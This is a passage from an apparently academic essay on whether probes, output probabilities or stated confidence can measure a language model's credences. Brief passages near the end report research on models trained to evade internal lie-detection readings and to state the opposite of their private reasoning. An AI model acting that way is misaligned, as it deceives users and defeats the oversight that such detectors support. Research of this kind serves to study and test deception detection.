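- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

The list grew out of an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), in which they rebuilt two published probing methods for LLaMA 30B. The first method, which fits a probe to labeled statements, correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy on the negations only to between 53% and 60%. The probe had apparently learned a feature that accompanies truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

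The second method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), replaces labels with a coherence condition. It gives a claim the value p⁺ and its negation the value p⁻, and trains the probe to minimize

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss pushes the two values to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The rebuilt probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect negation, averaging about 0.97 or more on plain sentences and less than 0.04 on negated ones. The loss also rules out graded credences because it drives the probe to extremes, whatever the model's own uncertainty is. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

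Some of this criticism applies only to those particular probes. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layer of a 60-layer network and two others no more than eight layers before it. Later evidence favors the middle layers, where probes handle negation better. More recent probes also allow for claims that are neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identified three flawed assumptions in earlier probing and built a probe with more than two classes to avoid them.

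Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used that probe to test coherence in 12 instruction-tuned models. They measured the probabilities of true, false and neither for a claim P, another claim x, and the sentence "Given x, P". They calculated how far these nine probabilities would have to move to fit a single joint distribution. The median adjustment was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject, so the readings were close to coherent. But they had trained the probe for "Given x, P" on labels from the same logic of conditionals that defines coherence in the test. A probe that reproduced its labels well would therefore give nearly coherent readings even if the model's own beliefs were incoherent.

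A more basic objection is that researchers can label only settled, unambiguous claims, and on those claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to check online. More data of the same kind can't separate truth from these properties. Herrmann and Levinstein respond by requiring a feature to meet all four standards at once, since one that meets a single standard by accident is less likely to meet the rest.

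Judged this way, the truth direction that Du and colleagues carried from base to post-trained models does fairly well on simple statements. It was accurate on several subjects, and adding or subtracting it changed the model's verdict. Directions for the correctness of a model's own answers do worse, often failing on a new dataset. Only one small reinforcement learning run tested whether the model uses such a direction, and steering along it had no more effect than steering at random. The case for calling a reading a belief is therefore weakest for the correctness of the model's own answers, which matters most for its confidence in them.

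### Where a probe's scale comes from

Even a representation that met all four standards for true and false claims would leave the question of degree. Write p_i for the probability that a logistic probe gives claim i. Fitting the probe's constant b sets the derivative of the log loss with respect to b to zero, which means that

Σ ( p_i − y_i ) = 0

where y_i is 1 if the researcher labeled the claim true and 0 otherwise. The probe's average output on its training claims is therefore the share of them that are true, whatever the model thinks of them.

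Suppose half of the training claims are true, and the probe gives a new claim a probability of 50%. If the researcher adds more true claims of the same kinds, so that 70% are true, the fitted b rises by about log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The probe then gives the same claim a probability of 70%, even though the network and its hidden states haven't changed.

Refitting a probe after training can hide a change in the scores. If reinforcement learning adds 2 to every claim's score, a refit probe lowers its bias term b by 2 and outputs the same probabilities as before. The probe would be well calibrated on both models, and a researcher who looked only at calibration would conclude that training had changed nothing.

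Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with an investor who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the investor reverses each tip and makes excellent forecasts. These forecasts use only the uncle's information, but the uncle doesn't believe them or trade on them.

An overconfident weather forecaster is a closer comparison for calibration. Suppose the forecaster says 90% on days when it rains 70% of the time. A listener who has kept records will hear "90%" and plan for 70%. The listener's number is the better one to act on, but the forecaster's credence is still 90%. In the same way, if post-training had made a model overconfident internally, a supervised probe refitted on labels would correct the overconfidence without revealing it.

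Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Harding's condition that a genuine representation must be able to misrepresent. They consider it redundant for truth, since a representation of truth can always mark a false claim as true. The condition adds something for degrees of belief, because a model can be too confident on average. A calibrated probe can be wrong about single claims, but it can't be too confident on average on data like its training data.

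AUROC doesn't help here because it depends only on the order of the credences, not their level. Credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 put three claims in the same order as credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, but only someone with the first set would bet at even odds that each claim is true.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem early, in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared two ways of getting answers from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both base models. One used the model's own output probabilities, and the other used a linear probe on the final layer, fitted to labeled question–answer pairs. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right with GPT-J.

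| GPT-J | BoolQ (yes–no questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Other researchers had taken the probe's advantage as a sign that models "lie". Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three kinds instead:

- confabulation, where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure
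- "deception", where the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right
- heterogeneity, where the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others.

The paper puts "deception" in quotation marks because it doesn't claim that the models intend anything. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, most disagreements involved a probe or an output with low confidence. The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than from a larger number of confident correct answers.

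The probes' training labels also explain part of this. The probes were trained on a full training set, while the models answered without any examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs and compared its answers with the original model's probe. The fine-tuned model was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

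A misplaced threshold could also produce some of the "deception". Suppose a model's log-odds for a claim correspond to a probability of 20%, and an offset of 3 is added to them before the output, raising it to 83%. If the claim is false, a probe that reads the 20% will be confidently right while the output is confidently wrong, even though the network contains only one estimate and a constant. On CREAK, both models' outputs were right about half of the time. The small model that Villuri and colleagues repaired with one new threshold had similar accuracy before the repair, so accuracy alone can't show whether GPT-J had the same fault.

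### Candidates for a post-trained model's credence

Suppose a base model assigns an answer 60% probability, and the post-trained model assigns the same answer 95%. At least five numbers could count as the post-trained model's credence.

| Candidate | What sets its scale | What it assumes | If training taught new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | Pretraining | Post-training changed no opinions | Fails, because it reflects what the base model knew |
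| Post-trained model's output, recalibrated | Labels | The output keeps the ranking, and one correction suits all questions | Works if the correction still fits |
| Frozen probe | Labels used before training | The old direction and cutoff keep their meaning | A truth probe can register them, but a correctness probe may go on predicting old failures |
| Refit probe | New labels | The model relies on what the probe finds | Works, but can't show whether the level changed |
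| Stated confidence trained from a probe | The probe's labels | The probe's score is the right number to state | Out of date until researchers refit the probe and retrain |

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, which requires no labels. This can make the post-trained model underconfident, because post-training changes some answers. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those the base model is right 20% of the time and the post-trained model 70%. If the base model were perfectly calibrated and the post-trained model matched its confidence, the post-trained model would be underconfident by 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points, on average across all questions.

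Disagreements also distort the temperature. If the base model gives YES 30% and the post-trained model prefers YES, no temperature can bring YES below 50%. The closest match is exactly 50%, which takes an infinite temperature. (Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options when the base model gives the new answer less than an equal share. With four options it doesn't always hold, because the base model may favor the successor's close second choice.)

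Their remedy is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, this cut the average calibration error across 57 exam subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.097 from a temperature fitted on a small set of labels. The method works well for calibration, but as a measure of credence it leaves out the questions on which training changed the model's answer.

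A base model can improve another model's calibration without being its ancestor. Luo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070 with a Gemma base model, and to 0.080 with a Llama one. Neither base model contains any of GPT-4o's earlier beliefs. They apparently supply a good estimate of how hard a question is for language models in general, so improving a model's calibration with its own ancestor isn't evidence that the ancestor's credences survive in the later model.

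The same study gives one of the few stage-by-stage measurements of overconfidence. For a series of models that the research institute Ai2 trained from Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error on the medical questions was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after preference training with DPO, and 0.252 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable rewards (RLVR). In this series, nearly all of the increase after SFT came from DPO.

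Recalibrating the post-trained model's output takes account of what it has learned since pretraining, but here too someone has to choose the scale. Output probabilities depend on a temperature that the user sets, whereas a credence should depend only on the model. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, normally 1, isn't arbitrary, since the model learned to estimate the next token at that setting. This reasoning suits a base model, but after training on rewards, the probabilities at temperature 1 also reflect which answers earned reward, so they no longer simply estimate how a text continues. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) similarly argues that different training phases and uses call for different output distributions, which can conflict. It therefore advises against treating token probabilities as the probabilities of events, and recommends that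 models write out a probability as part of the answer.

Of the five, only a frozen probe can show a change of level inside the network, because its cutoff was set before training. The meaning of such a change is less clear. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed Datalog models, the frozen probe's scores for most underivable puzzles had crossed the cutoff. The models may have come to regard those puzzles as derivable, or the old cutoff may no longer have separated belief from disbelief. Herrmann and Levinstein choose not to require beliefs to stay stable while a model's weights change, so their standards don't rule out a real change of credence. Any internal reading may also fail when the reward depends on it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) gives an example, a model trained to evade such a reading.

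### Training a model to state its probe's score

The last candidate has the model state the probe's score in its own words. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two post-trained reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Each model reasoned about a factual question, answered it and stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers fitted a probe to the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions, and tested it on that dataset and three others.

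| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | NQ-open | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.729 | 0.267 | 0.440 | 0.066 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.529 | 0.436 | 0.661 |
| Calibration error, probe | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.075 |

The probe's scale transferred surprisingly well from one set of factual questions to another, even where the model was right far less often. On math problems, however, only its ranking transferred, as one would expect if the ranking comes from the network and the scale from the trivia labels.

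To get these scores into the output, Xi and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each one with the probe's score. They kept only the responses whose wording still fitted the new number, then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on them without reinforcement learning. On the three datasets not used for training, the fine-tuned model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Correcting the original model's stated confidence with a curve fitted on TriviaQA left an error of 0.274 and couldn't improve AUROC.

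Another of their experiments separates the ranking from the scale. They trained a comparison model on labels from the fraction of sampled answers that were right, instead of from the probe. They also made two hybrid sets of labels. One combined the comparison's ranking of the responses with the probe's values, and the other combined the probe's ranking with the comparison's values.

| Labels used to train stated confidence | Calibration error on new datasets |
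|---|---|
| Fraction of samples right | 0.228 |
| Same ranking, probe's values | 0.233 |
| Probe's ranking, same values | 0.145 |
| Probe's ranking and values | 0.113 |

On TriviaQA, the probe's values alone cut the error from 0.096 to 0.047, but on new data they did not help without the probe's ranking. Xi and colleagues suggest that the new model can learn the ranking because that ranking reflects information in the hidden states, whereas the sampled fractions include variation that a model can only memorize.

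The new numbers may not be credences. A credence applies to a particular claim, such as "York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture", but the probe's score depends mostly on the question. Among several answers to the same question, the original Qwen model's probe ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65. If a model samples both York and Glasgow, the two answers can get similar scores, although at most one can be right. Training did make stated confidence more coherent. Confidence in mutually exclusive answers should never add up to more than 100%, but it exceeded 200% on 33.3% of questions before training and still did on 13.3% after.

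The difference between calibration and belief is clearest for confident misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's average score was 0.67. Xi and colleagues list this as a failure to detect errors, which it is for a user. But if the model believes the misconception, a faithful measure of its credence should be high.

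### Whether there must be a single credence

All five candidates assume that a single number represents the model's credence. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might instead track truth by different means in different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this possibility. Averaging the probe and the output beat the probe alone in four of six tests, so each contained information that the other lacked. Liu and colleagues attribute most disagreements between the two to different prediction pathways.

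Role-play makes the question harder, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist writes as someone who believes false things. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they wrote in their private reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

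Two claims may also get the same probe score even though the model finds a rival to one of them plausible. For example, it may accept that Oslo is in Norway without ruling out that it is in Sweden. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if its probability stays above a threshold given any other claim that the model doesn't reject, and they grade its stability by the share of those claims for which this holds. Among beliefs with matched probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. A probe could therefore give the same credence before and after post-training even if the training made the belief much easier to dislodge.

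Some philosophers and researchers conclude that looking for an internal state is the wrong approach. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that an internal representation of a claim need not be a belief in it, because imagining is also a representational state and only belief is defective when it is false. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) infers beliefs from consistent answers instead of internal states. By that standard, instruction tuning left Mistral 7B's accuracy and logical coherence unchanged on one set of questions, though the test did not involve degrees of belief. Consistency is harder to find when beliefs are measured in degrees. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that the credences models report violate basic axioms of probability.

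Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the best evidence that one number can nonetheless be enough. They treat belief as a hidden variable z between 0 and 1, and ask whether a value inferred from some of a model's responses predicts the others. Their cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each of 500 cases in each domain, they put 16 different prompts to the model. Some asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, for example whether to test the patient if a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

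log-odds of acting = a + b · log-odds(z)

so that the model acts more often as z rises and is evenly split at one threshold.

For the most capable models, z inferred from stated probabilities ranked the decisions well, and vice versa, with scores between 0.8 and 0.95 on a generalized form of AUROC. Adding a second hidden variable brought no detectable improvement. Less capable models were much less predictable. Their responses to different framings sometimes seemed to depend on a shared variable, but the numerical scale differed between framings.

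This answers the strongest version of the piecemeal view for capable models making ordinary decisions. It doesn't cover characters with false beliefs or users who push back. It also doesn't show that z is a fixed property of the weights, because Smolin and Wilder found that z changed over the course of a model's reasoning.

The scale of z also has to be fixed, and Smolin and Wilder use the model's stated probabilities to do this. Decisions alone couldn't fix it, because a and b would absorb any stretch or shift in the log-odds of z. But decisions at known stakes can show whether stated probabilities have drifted from whatever guides the model's choices. Suppose researchers ran the same prompts on successive checkpoints of one training run. If training raised only the model's stated confidence, its decisions would stay the same, and it would begin to turn down bets that its stated probabilities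 favored. If training raised its credence, stated probabilities and decisions would move together.
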